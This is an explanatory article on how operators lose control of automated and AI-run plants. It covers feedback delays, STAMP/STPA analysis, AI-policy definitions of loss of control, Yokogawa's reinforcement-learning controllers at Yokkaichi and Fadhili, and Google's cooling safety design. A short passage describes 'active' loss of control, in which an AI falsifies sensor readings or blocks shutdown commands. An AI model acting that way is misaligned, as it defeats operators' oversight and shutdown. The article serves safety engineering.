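# How people lose control of automated and AI-run industrial systems

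## How industrial plants are controlled, and what losing control means

Industrial control means keeping a physical process, such as a boiler, a distillation column or an electricity grid, near the conditions its owners want and away from conditions that would wreck it or hurt people. Automatic controllers do most of this by reading instruments and adjusting valves, pumps, heaters and generators, often many times a minute. Operators, the people responsible for running the plant, set targets and watch from a control room. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Most controllers follow fixed rules that engineers wrote, but some newer ones follow rules that a machine-learning program derived from plant data or simulated trials.

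Operators lose control of a plant when they can no longer keep it within its safe limits. They may be unable to see what is happening, understand it, or act in time, or their actions may have no effect. This can happen because a part breaks, but also when every part works as designed. Writers on AI safety also use "loss of control" for AI systems that escape human direction, a meaning that overlaps with the industrial one.

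### A heated tank

Suppose a tank holds 6,000 kilograms of a liquid with the heat capacity of water. Liquid at 20 °C flows in at 100 kilograms a minute and the same amount flows out, so the contents are replaced about once an hour. Steam passing through a coil warms the liquid. The next stage of the plant needs the liquid at 70 °C, so that is the setpoint, the target value the controller is meant to maintain. Above 80 °C the liquid gives off vapour that can catch fire, so 80 °C is the safe limit.

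A thermometer in the tank (the sensor) measures the temperature. The controller, usually a small computer, compares the reading with the setpoint and calculates a correction. A motorised steam valve (the actuator) makes the correction. The tank and its contents (the process) warm up or cool down, the thermometer registers the change, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this a feedback loop, because the result of each action comes back as a measurement.

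With the valve half open the coil delivers about 350 kilowatts, just enough to warm the incoming liquid by 50 degrees. Suppose that the heat rises in proportion to the valve opening, and that the controller follows one of the simplest useful rules:

valve opening (%) = 50 + 10 × (70 − measured temperature)

Each degree of shortfall opens the valve by ten percentage points, and each degree of excess closes it by ten. Now the incoming liquid turns colder, from 20 to 10 °C. The tank begins to cool, the controller opens the valve, and the temperature settles at about 69 °C with the valve 59% open. The controller needs no information about the cause, which is the great strength of feedback. (Most real controllers also add up the remaining error over time and keep correcting until it is gone.)

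Feedback control is vulnerable to delay. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, separates three sources of delay: the actuator may respond late to a command, the process takes time to react, and the sensor may deliver readings only at intervals. The rule above keeps the tank steady if heat from the coil takes five minutes to show up at the thermometer, but fails if it takes twenty. With the longer delay, the controller keeps adding steam because the reading is still low. The heat arrives when the tank no longer needs it, and the controller then cuts the steam for too long. The temperature ends up swinging between roughly 58 and 82 °C, about once every 70 minutes. The rule uses a correction of 10 percentage points per degree. The loop stays stable up to about 19 with a five-minute delay, but only up to about 5 with a twenty-minute delay.

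### The layers of a plant

A refinery or chemical plant has hundreds or thousands of such loops. The field controllers that run them are the lowest level of the plant's control structure, and each controls one valve or a few machines. The control-room system collects and displays their readings, raises alarms and sends them the operators' setpoints. When the equipment is spread over long distances, as on a power grid or pipeline, engineers usually call this system SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

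Many plants add a layer of supervisory optimisation, a program that chooses the setpoints. For the tank, it might calculate from the price of steam and the day's orders that 67 °C is enough until noon. The optimiser doesn't move the valve, but the controller below it will try to hold the tank at whatever temperature the optimiser sets. An AI system can serve as the optimiser, or it can replace a field controller and move the valve itself.

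The safety instrumented system has its own thermometer, logic and shut-off valve on the steam line, so that one fault cannot disable both it and the main controller. Its only task is to shut off the steam if the tank reaches, say, 78 °C, whatever the main controller is commanding. Engineers call such a shutdown a trip. They commonly design the valve to close if its power fails.

A safety instrumented system covers only the dangers its designers foresaw, and it needs a safe state to put the process in. Switching off a hospital's electricity supply, for example, is hardly safe. The tank does have a safe state, since it merely cools without steam. But when it trips, the next unit loses its supply of warm liquid, and the operators there have their own disturbance to handle. Engineers call this kind of link coupling.

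The protection must also work in time. Leveson points out that a safeguard of this type has to detect the danger, measure it, diagnose it and respond before the loss occurs. She contrasts it with safeguards that protect simply by being present. Old railway signals had weights that dropped the arm to "stop" if the cable broke, and an electrical circuit that runs through a cabinet door goes dead when somebody opens the door. Computer-based protection is more flexible and can act at a distance, but it can fail in more ways.

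Computers also changed what operators could perceive. People who worked the machinery by hand could hear it, feel it vibrate and notice that it was hot. Leveson notes that even a flickering gauge needle was informative, because the flicker showed that the gauge was connected and free to move. In a control room, operators have only the information that designers chose to give them. If the designers did not anticipate a situation, they probably did not anticipate what an operator would need to see in it either.

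### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Suppose the optimiser proposes to raise the tank's setpoint to 74 °C. If the change takes effect only after an operator approves it, the operator is in the loop. If the setpoint changes by itself and the operator can stop or reverse it, the operator is on the loop. An operator who gets no chance to intervene, or who learns of the change afterwards, is out of the loop. The same person can hold all three positions in one shift, approving the optimiser's larger changes, supervising its smaller ones and having no part in the field controller's second-by-second corrections. Researchers also use a finer, ten-level scale of automation.

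Whether a person is really on the loop depends partly on whether they have time to act. If the flow through the tank stops while the valve stays half open, 350 kilowatts go into 6,000 kilograms of standing liquid. The temperature rises by about 0.8 °C a minute and passes the safe limit after twelve minutes, or after six if the valve is fully open. An operator who needs ten minutes to notice an alarm, find its cause and reach the right command is on the loop in the first case but would act too late in the second, even though the job description is the same.

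Approval in advance can also fail, because the person approving an action may not recognize that it is unsafe. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) observe that companies secured such plants on the assumption that decisions move at human pace. They recommend approval gates, narrow permissions and ways to undo an action. But they also describe a hypothetical case in which a grid operator, short of time and tired of alerts, approves an AI assistant's unsafe switching advice because it looks procedurally correct.

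### Accidents in which no part fails

Engineers have traditionally explained accidents as chains of events. In the standard example, given in *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), moisture gets into a pressure tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under its working pressure, and the fragments injure people. Engineers then try to prevent accidents by breaking the chain with better steel, a barrier or a spare part. Leveson (2004) accepted that such models work well where physical components fail, but objected that they steer investigators towards some causes and away from others. In the journal *Safety Science*, she proposed a different model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

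STAMP starts from safety constraints, which are conditions that must always hold, such as "the liquid stays below 80 °C". An accident happens when the control structure does not enforce a constraint. That structure includes the field controller, the operator, the managers who set procedures and the regulators above them. Enforcement can fail because a part breaks, but STAMP puts at least as much weight on interactions between parts that meet their specifications.

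The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is the best-known example in Leveson's book. The landing legs normally produced a spurious signal as they unfolded. The software treated that signal as evidence of touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the ground. The book also describes a British chemical reactor where a computer controlled the order of the valves. The plant was safe only if cooling water flowed whenever catalyst entered the reactor. Every component, including the software, worked as specified, but together they created the hazard. Leveson suggests that designers might have used a simple mechanical interlock to keep the catalyst valve shut while the water valve was closed. Both cases involved conventional software, not AI.

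*Engineering a Safer World* lists four conditions for any controller, human or automatic, to control a process: it must have a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an adequate model of how the process behaves. For the tank, each of these conditions can fail to hold even when all the equipment works.

Suppose first that the company switches to a new liquid that gives off flammable vapour at 65 °C, and nobody changes the settings. The controller holds the tank at 70 °C perfectly, but the tank is dangerous the whole time because 70 °C is now the wrong goal. The safety instrumented system does not help, since its trip point of 78 °C was set for the old liquid.

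People can lose control of a plant because the equipment they control is too weak to correct the problem. Suppose two ingredients in the tank begin to react and release 500 kilowatts of heat. The controller closes the steam valve, and the safety instrumented system closes its own. The incoming cold liquid can carry off only about 420 kilowatts at 80 °C, so the temperature still passes the limit. Everyone in the control room may understand what is happening, but they can only shut off the heating and have no cooler to turn on.

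Failures of observation are less obvious. Say the designers mounted both thermometers in the outlet pipe, where technicians can reach them easily. Operators stop the flow for a routine reason, and the liquid standing in the pipe cools. Both thermometers report the pipe's temperature correctly, so the controller opens the steam valve all the way, although the tank itself is not too cold. Six minutes later the contents are above 80 °C while the screen still shows a cold tank, and the protective system stays idle because it also relies on the temperature in the pipe. Similar faults have occurred in real plants. Leveson writes that in several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, the valve indicators showed whether the valve had electrical power, not its actual position. The valve at Three Mile Island had also stuck, so that accident did include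 a broken part, but the indicator helped to hide it from the operators.

The last condition is an adequate model, and a change in the delay can make a model inadequate. If engineers fit a smaller mixing pump to save electricity, heat might take twenty minutes to reach the thermometer instead of five. The factor of 10 in the controller's rule was in effect a model of the old tank, and that model is now out of date, so the temperature begins to swing. The safety instrumented system trips at 78 °C, as designed, but unless somebody works out the cause, the operators will restart the tank and it will trip again. An operator who takes over by hand and still assumes a five-minute delay can easily produce the same swings. According to Leveson, most accidents in which components interact badly stem from this kind of mismatch between a controller's model and the real process.

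In three of the four cases, the separate protection system failed along with the main control system. Its hardware was independent, but the designers had based both systems on the same assumptions about the liquid, the sources of heat or where to measure.

Engineers use STAMP to look for such cases in advance with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Next, they draw the control structure, with every command and every line of feedback. Then they check whether each command could be unsafe because a controller fails to give it when needed, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. For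 example, closing the steam valve seven minutes after the flow stopped may be too late. Finally, they look for circumstances that could produce each unsafe command. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies the method to companies that develop advanced AI, sorts these circumstances by their place in the loop: a bad decision on good feedback, bad or late feedback, a correct command that never takes effect, or a process that does not respond as expected.

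Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every accident scenario the others found and many more, at lower cost. They developed the method, and some of the comparisons come from workshops devoted to it, so their claim calls for some caution. Barrett and colleagues, who favour the method, note that no technique of this kind can guarantee a complete list of hazards. Their detailed analysis also leaves out automatic controllers that are themselves AI systems, the arrangement that matters most in a plant.

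### Loss of control in AI policy

In AI policy, "loss of control" usually means losing control of the AI system itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, as the large language models behind chatbots can. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which supports the Union's AI Act, lists loss of control among the risks that developers who sign it must assess. In the wording that Barrett and colleagues quote, the risk comes from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

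These definitions differ on recovery. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared the Code with the previous edition of the Safety Report and found that the Code does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, whereas the Report described a loss with no clear way back. The 2026 edition keeps a similarly high bar. Engineers set a much lower one. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation the phrase can mean an aircraft's departure from its intended flight path, and in the car industry a vehicle's rotation away from the path its driver intended. Pilots and drivers often recover from both. (The same authors grade AI cases by severity and persistence.)

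For industrial plants, the more important difference is whether the thing being controlled is the physical process or an AI model. All four tank cases are losses of control in the engineering sense, but none involves an AI model that anyone failed to direct or shut down. An AI agent might also slip out of its developers' control without affecting any plant equipment. A controller that a company trained to run one chemical column is AI, but it is not general-purpose AI, so neither the Report's definition nor the Code's applies to it, even if the column goes out of control.

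In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that most writing on the subject never establishes what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Like Leveson, they require goals and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They add that the controller needs enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs the process, which the tank without a cooler lacks, and that the goals of the parts must fit together. On this account, disruption alone can make people lose control, without any AI gaining it. The definition would be a poor basis for a regulation because it is broad enough to cover governments and schoolteachers. But plant engineers will recognise the paper's point that control exists at different levels and for different people. When the safety instrumented system trips the tank, the field controller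 has lost control of the temperature, the operators have kept the tank safe, and the operators of the next unit may be about to lose control of their unit.

Writers on AI also distinguish passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people stop exercising effective oversight. The Safety Report describes this as over-reliance on AI for decisions or other important functions. In the active form, an AI system works against the people trying to control it. The Safety Report concentrates on this form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both in its definition.

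In the tank example, passive loss would look like a year in which the optimiser works well and the operators accept every setpoint it proposes. By then nobody runs the tank by hand, and the staff who knew why 80 °C was the limit have retired. The screens and the override button still work, but the operators no longer have an adequate model of the process, and perhaps no goals of their own for it. Active loss would require an AI system that attacked the operators' means of observing and acting, for example by falsifying the temperature readings or blocking the shutdown command. The simple temperature controller described above cannot do either.

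The distinction does not cover every case. Operators can lose control of the tank because the thermometers are in the wrong pipe, even if they are alert and well trained and no machine is working against them. From here on, "loss of control" is used in the engineering sense to mean operators' inability to keep a system within its safe limits, unless the text says otherwise.

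## Chemical and gas plants run by learned controllers

A few chemical and gas plants now use learned controllers to move their valves. The best-documented cases use FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), an algorithm that the Japanese control-systems maker Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. An FKDPP controller has controlled a distillation column in Japan since 2022. In 2025, Yokogawa announced that several FKDPP controllers were running part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

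Each of these controllers does one narrow job, unlike a general-purpose AI agent. In Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa says that generative AI gives recommendations to plant staff, but that companies do not yet use it for closed-loop control, in which a program's commands go straight to the equipment.

### The job at Yokkaichi

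The Japanese column is at a plant in Yokkaichi. The chemical company JSR owned the plant during the first trial, and ENEOS Materials took it over in April 2022. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Waste heat from other units supplies a varying share of the energy, and steam supplies the rest. The liquid level has to stay close to a target because swings reduce the product's purity. Rain, a cold night or a change in the raw material can disturb the level.

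Plants usually automate such work with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. A PID controller adds three corrections: one for the present error (as in the heated tank's rule), one for the error that has built up over time, and one for how fast the error is changing. Many plants also run advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and gives the PID loops their setpoints. *From Automation to Autonomy*, a Yokogawa presentation (Chai, 2026), reports that engineers had tried model-based control and rule-based automation on this column without success. A PID loop acted on the liquid level, but operators set the two waste-heat valves themselves.

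They did so about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article that Yokogawa sponsored. In it, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, explains that his team looked for this kind of process and left alone the loops where conventional control worked well. The learned controller therefore took over decisions from people rather than from an older program, and those people were also the plant's fallback if the controller failed.

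### How the algorithm learns

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each step the controller reads the state of the process (levels, temperatures, flows), chooses an action, such as opening a valve by 2%, and receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns readings into actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

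r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The later terms matter because opening a valve may help for five minutes but cause trouble an hour later.

Engineers choose the reward, and with it the controller's goal. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Gopalakrishnan describes a scheme of rewards for moving towards the desired outcome and coded penalties for moving away from it. Neither company gives the Yokkaichi formula in its announcements, but an invented one shows how much depends on it:

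reward = −(level error in %)² − w × (steam in tonnes per hour)

Suppose one way of running the column keeps the level within 1% of target and uses 6 tonnes of steam an hour, while another lets the level drift by 3% and uses 3 tonnes. If the weight w is 2, the rewards are −13 and −15, and the controller learns to hold the level tightly. If w is 3, they are −19 and −18, and it learns to save steam. In the announcement by Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor whose group helped develop FKDPP, calls the design of the reward the key to reinforcement learning.

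The algorithm's full name describes how it handles many valves and instruments after little practice. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) explains the components of a close relative of FKDPP. "Factorial" refers to splitting up the choice of action. Ten valves with five possible moves each allow almost ten million combinations, but a controller that scores each valve's moves separately has only fifty scores to compare. Kernel methods estimate the value of a new situation from similar ones, so the controller doesn't have to visit every combination of temperatures and flows. Dynamic policy programming keeps each revision of the policy close to the last, which makes learning steadier when there are few trials. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*,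 Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa puts the number of learning trials at about 30.

The policy learned on a simulator because mistakes on a real column full of flammable hydrocarbons could be dangerous. The team built the simulator from the plant's design information, according to Yokogawa (2022); Control Global's article also mentions plant data. The policy therefore depends on the simulator's assumptions, much as the factor of 10 in the heated tank's rule depended on an assumption about delay. If the simulator is wrong, or the plant later changes, more training on the same simulator will not reveal the problem.

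The technical papers on these methods mostly cover simulations and small rigs. The 2020 paper used a commercial simulator of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, a raw material for glues and paints. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* used a simulation of the same process to test a more cautious method, designed to keep the policy improving even when engineers have chosen poor training settings. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara used physical equipment in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*. Yokogawa also ran a 2019 experiment on a training rig with three connected water tanks. The evidence about working plants comes from company announcements, conference talks and trade articles, several of them written or sponsored by Yokogawa.

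### From the simulator to the valves

The Yokkaichi project lasted 18 months, from August 2020 to February 2022, and the controller ran the valves by itself for only the last 35 days. The team first compared the trained policy with records of past operation, including periods when problems occurred. They then fed it live readings and checked whether it was stable, whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. When engineers could not explain a behaviour, or saw no clear energy saving, they retrained the policy.

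Such comparisons are limited because a record shows what the column did after an operator's command, but not what it would have done after the controller's. The next phase addressed this. For about six months the program proposed valve settings, and operators stayed in the loop by typing those they accepted into the control system. The team connected the program's output to the valves only after this phase, and moved the operators onto the loop.

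The program exchanged data with the plant's distributed control system, the network of field controllers and operator screens, through a standard software interface called OPC. According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited what it could command. The existing alarms, emergency shutdown and interlocks (which block an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed active. Operators could stop the AI at any time.

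In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff at the plant describe supervising the controller. It made valve moves that operators had not thought of, and during the 35 days several of them phoned a colleague to ask if they could stop it, even though they had a working off switch. Sakura reports that nobody had to take over. But the calls show how hard it is to supervise a controller that may be better at the job than its supervisor. An operator who sees an unfamiliar move can't easily tell whether it is clever or a mistake until the liquid level responds.

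The same staff said that if things went wrong, they could simply stop the AI and return to normal operation. For these two valves, that had meant an operator adjusted them every 15 minutes. This was an easy fallback in 2022, when the operators were used to doing it. It is less certain after four years of automatic running, because people can lose skills they rarely use.

### Results at Yokkaichi

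The controller ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and all the product met its specification. Hasegawa writes that the companies had aimed for at least 30 days. He also writes that the column had already made good product most of the time under manual control, so five weeks without a bad batch proves little about quality. The trial did show that a learned policy could control a real column through rain, snow and sudden temperature changes.

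The controller resumed control after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Over the year it had handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, and the companies say it cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote to the 2023 announcement gives the baseline as the steam the plant had used to maintain the liquid level, which may be less than the column's total steam use. Yokogawa called the trial a world first, based on its own survey of chemical plants in which AI directly moves the valves. Google had already used a learned controller for data-centre cooling.

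In 2026 Sakura reported more than four years of operation without problems caused by the model. This is much stronger evidence than 35 days, but it is still too little to show the reliability that a safety system needs. A controller that failed once every 16 months on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of running four years without a failure. The plant therefore has good reason to keep its separate protection.

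The companies' accounts also differ on whether the controller has stayed the same. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model remained in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. In the article that quotes the plant's staff, Yokogawa describes a new version, revised with operating data, that started in April 2022 after a shutdown. In the slides, Chai reports that there were no model changes or retuning, but also that the model "learned new process dynamics" after a plant modification in the second year. These statements may refer to different shutdowns. Whether the controller changed matters for safety, because a revised controller needs new tests, and one that keeps learning on the plant could drift from the behaviour that engineers approved.

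### Several agents at Fadhili

The oil company Aramco owns the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Raw natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, which engineers call acid gases. To remove them, a plant washes the gas with a solution of amines, chemicals that absorb the acid gases. It then heats the solution with steam to release the acid gases, and reuses the solution. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes acid gas removal as one of the most dynamic and energy-intensive parts of gas processing.

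The steps are tightly coupled. If operators pump more amine, the solution absorbs more acid gas, but cleaning it takes more steam. If they use less steam, the amine returns with acid gas still in it and absorbs less on the next pass. A controller that saves steam in one step can therefore require another controller to compensate elsewhere.

Yokogawa (2025) announced that "multiple, coordinated AI agents" based on FKDPP were controlling this unit directly. The companies introduced the agents in three phases, section by section, until the agents controlled the core of the process. As at Yokkaichi, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and then connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied.

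In the initial results, the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, the process was steadier, and operators intervened manually much less. The company published its own figures while a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement omits the comparison period and the number of interventions before and after, so outsiders cannot check how much of the saving came from the agents.

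Yokogawa did not say in the announcement how many agents there were, which valves each one moved or how they coordinated. In his interview with Chemical Processing, Gopalakrishnan described them as complementing each other, but also as "working independently". These can both be true if, for example, the agents learn together on one simulator and then each act on their own readings. Other arrangements would also fit his description, and some would be safer than others.

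More plants may soon use learned controllers. Yokogawa (2026) made AI functions a standard part of its CENTUM control system in a version released on 19 November 2026. *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary from Le Fil IA, reports that engineers can now run an FKDPP model as a block inside the field controller, and that operators can follow it on their usual screens like a PID loop. Yokogawa has supplied more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. Many owners may never use the function, but they no longer need a separate integration project to add a learned controller, and those who are happy with one may well add a second.

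### Two controllers that fail only together

Even two very simple controllers can work well separately and badly together. Take two neighbouring tanks, each with its own thermometer, steam valve and controller. Let y₁ and y₂ be the temperatures, in degrees above or below setpoint, and let u₁ and u₂ be the valve openings, in percentage points above or below normal. Because of the way the pipes run, each valve warms its own tank by one degree per point and the other tank by two:

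y₁ = u₁ + 2u₂

y₂ = 2u₁ + u₂

Engineers write this as y = Gu, where G is the matrix [[1, 2], [2, 1]]. For simplicity, the temperatures respond immediately. Each controller closes its valve while its own tank is too hot and opens it while the tank is too cold, at a speed proportional to the error:

du₁/dt = −k·y₁

du₂/dt = −k·y₂

The positive number k sets the speed. This is the "integral" part of PID control, and no AI is involved.

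An engineer who tests the first controller alone leaves the other valve at its normal opening, so u₂ = 0 and y₁ = u₁. The equation becomes du₁/dt = −k·u₁, so any disturbance dies away, halving about every seven minutes if k is 0.1 per minute. The other controller passes the same test.

With both controllers on, adding the two equations gives

d(u₁ + u₂)/dt = −k(y₁ + y₂) = −3k(u₁ + u₂)

and subtracting them gives

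d(u₁ − u₂)/dt = −k(y₁ − y₂) = +k(u₁ − u₂)

The sum of the valve openings shrinks at rate 3k, faster than in the separate tests. But the difference between them grows at rate k, doubling about every seven minutes, so any disturbance that moves the valves by different amounts will grow without limit. The table shows what happens if valve 1 starts one point too far open.

| Minutes | Valve 1 (points) | Valve 2 (points) | Tank 1 (°C from setpoint) | Tank 2 (°C from setpoint) |
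|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| 10 | +1.4 | −1.3 | −1.3 | +1.4 |
| 20 | +3.7 | −3.7 | −3.7 | +3.7 |
| 30 | +10.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 | +10.0 |

The cause is that each valve affects the other tank twice as much as its own. Suppose controller 1 closes its valve by one point to cool tank 1 by one degree. That also cools tank 2 by two degrees, so controller 2 opens its valve by two points to compensate, which warms tank 1 by four degrees. Tank 1 is now three degrees warmer than when it started, so controller 1 closes its valve further. In a real plant this would continue until a valve was fully open or fully closed, or a protective system tripped.

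Operators would have trouble finding the fault on their screens. After half an hour, tank 1 is ten degrees too cold and its valve is well open, while tank 2 is ten degrees too hot and its valve is well closed. Each controller appears to be correcting for a disturbance in the right direction, so an operator might look for a nonexistent leak or thermometer fault.

Engineers have had a test for this problem since 1966, when Edgar Bristol published a measure called the relative gain. It is the effect of a valve on its measurement when the other valve stays still, divided by its effect when the other controller is holding its own measurement at setpoint. In the example, one point on valve 1 warms tank 1 by one degree if valve 2 stays still. If controller 2 holds y₂ at zero, then u₂ must equal −2u₁, and

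y₁ = u₁ + 2(−2u₁) = −3u₁

The relative gain is therefore 1 ÷ (−3), or −1/3. A value of 1 would mean the other controller makes no difference to the valve's effect, and a negative value means it reverses that effect.

Slowing the controllers gives operators more time but does not solve the problem. If the two controllers have different speeds, k₁ and k₂, the product of the two growth rates is −3k₁k₂. This is negative for any positive speeds, so one of the growth rates is always positive.

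Swapping the pairings does fix the problem. The controller that reads tank 1 then moves valve 2, and the one that reads tank 2 moves valve 1. The sum of the openings still shrinks at the rate 3k, and the difference now shrinks too, at the rate k. The relative gain of the new pairs is 4/3. Engineers can also use a single controller that reads both temperatures and moves both valves. The FKDPP controller at Yokkaichi similarly moves both waste-heat valves.

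Operators can also stop the runaway by putting either loop in manual, which fixes one valve and lets the remaining controller bring its own tank back to setpoint. They must then correct the other tank themselves, and opening its valve to warm it will end up cooling it. Suppose they have taken over valve 2 and tank 2 is too cold. They open the valve by one point, and the tank warms by one degree. Controller 1 then closes its valve by two points to protect tank 1, which leaves tank 2 three degrees colder than when they started. An operator who doesn't know about the coupling will probably open the valve again.

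### Testing learned controllers together

Neither Aramco nor Yokogawa has reported a failure of this kind at Fadhili. The two-tank example is also far simpler than a gas plant, and Yokogawa describes its agents as coordinated. But the interaction comes from the coupling in the process, so a learned controller has to deal with it as much as a PID loop does. If engineers trained two agents separately, each on a simulator in which the other's valve never moved, both could pass every test and still become unstable when run together. Leveson's model describes this kind of accident, in which every component meets its specification.

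Training the agents together is the natural remedy, because a policy that upsets the other tank then earns a poor reward. But it can also produce controllers that become unstable when one of them is switched to manual. Suppose controller 1 learns while controller 2, the faster of the two, is running. Opening valve 1 then eventually cools tank 1, so controller 1 learns to open its valve when the tank is too hot. The equations show that this pair is stable. Putting a loop in manual stopped the runaway in the original example, but switching controller 2 to manual here starts one, because opening valve 1 warms tank 1 again. Controller 1 responds to a hot tank by opening the valve, which makes the tank hotter, so it opens the valve further.

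Engineers therefore have to test every combination of controllers that operators could leave running. Five agents with separate off switches allow 32 combinations. Introducing agents in phases, as at Fadhili, adds to the work because each new agent changes the process that the earlier ones control, so earlier test results may no longer hold. A single switch that stops every agent would leave fewer cases to test, but operators would then have to take over the whole unit at once.

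## Data-centre cooling: one system designed for human takeover and one whose override failed

Operators who switch off a learned controller don't have to run the plant by hand if a simpler automatic controller can take over. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built such a fallback into a cooling system announced in 2018. A year later, a conventional control system at an Amazon data centre in Tokyo stopped responding. Two emergency cooling modes failed in part of the building, and staff had to find and reset equipment by hand while servers overheated.

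Both plants had to remove heat continuously, because servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Typically, chillers (large refrigeration machines) cool water, pumps circulate it, air handlers use it to cool the air in the server rooms, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. If this stops, operators may have little time to respond. In a room with 5,000 cubic metres of air and a megawatt of running servers, the air would warm by one degree every six seconds if it alone absorbed the heat. Real rooms warm more slowly because racks, walls and the cold water left in the pipes absorb much of it.

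### From advice to direct control

The first version of Google's cooling system recommended settings, which operators reviewed and carried out. Google (2016) reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. But the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and they asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed, which changed the settings itself in several data centres while operators supervised it.

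Every five minutes, a program in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The program discarded combinations that broke a safety limit or whose effects it could not predict with confidence, then chose the remaining one that should use the least energy. It sent these settings to the data centre, where the local control system checked them again before applying them.

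The two checks used separate lists of limits, one written by operators for the cloud program and one in the local control system, so a mistake in the cloud could not by itself push the plant past the local limits. Google also confined the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

Operators' commands took priority over the AI's, and operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the plant to the conventional rules in the on-site control system. If monitoring showed that the AI had broken a safety limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. The designers also smoothed these transfers, because a sudden change of settings can disturb a plant.

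When operators at Google switched off the AI, an older program resumed control, whereas operators at Yokkaichi had to go back to manual control. Google's operators therefore had much less to do at the moment of takeover, which made it easier for them to switch the AI off when in doubt.

Gamble and Gao report that the savings in electricity per unit of cooling, relative to the plant's past performance, grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Their post is good evidence of how Google designed the takeover. It is weak evidence of how well the takeover worked, because they do not say how often operators overrode the AI or how often the automatic fallback took effect.

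### Uncertain predictions and conflicting limits

The later paper *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) contains much more technical detail. Luo's team and Trane, a building-controls supplier, tested an algorithm similar to Google's for three months at each of two sites. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the algorithm cut energy use by 9% at a university's chiller plant and by 13% at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The survey classifies these trials as reinforcement learning, but doesn't classify Google's data-centre system that way without a public primary source to confirm it.

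At each step the program evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as the chilled-water temperature and the number of running pumps. Every combination already satisfied 59 fixed limits on commands. Another 24 limits applied to results that the program had to predict, such as the temperature the water would actually reach.

It used ten neural networks with the same structure, trained from different random starting points. When the ten gave similar answers, the program treated the prediction as reliable. When they disagreed, it added a safety margin. If μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ their standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread), the program kept a combination only if

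μ + σ ≤ limit

Suppose the water must not exceed 7 °C. For one combination of settings, the networks predict 6.6 °C on average with a spread of 0.2. The program adds the two to get 6.8 and keeps the combination. For another, they predict 6.4 °C with a spread of 0.8, which adds up to 7.2, so the program discards it even though the average prediction is cooler. The program also added the spread to predicted energy use, so it would choose settings with a prediction of 400 kilowatts and a spread of 10 (410 in total) over settings with a prediction of 390 and a spread of 30 (420).

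In about 5% of its decisions, the program reversed this preference and favoured promising settings for which the networks' predictions differed. It did this to collect new data, because the team had no accurate simulator. It ran these experiments on working cooling plants, but only with settings that had passed the safety filters.

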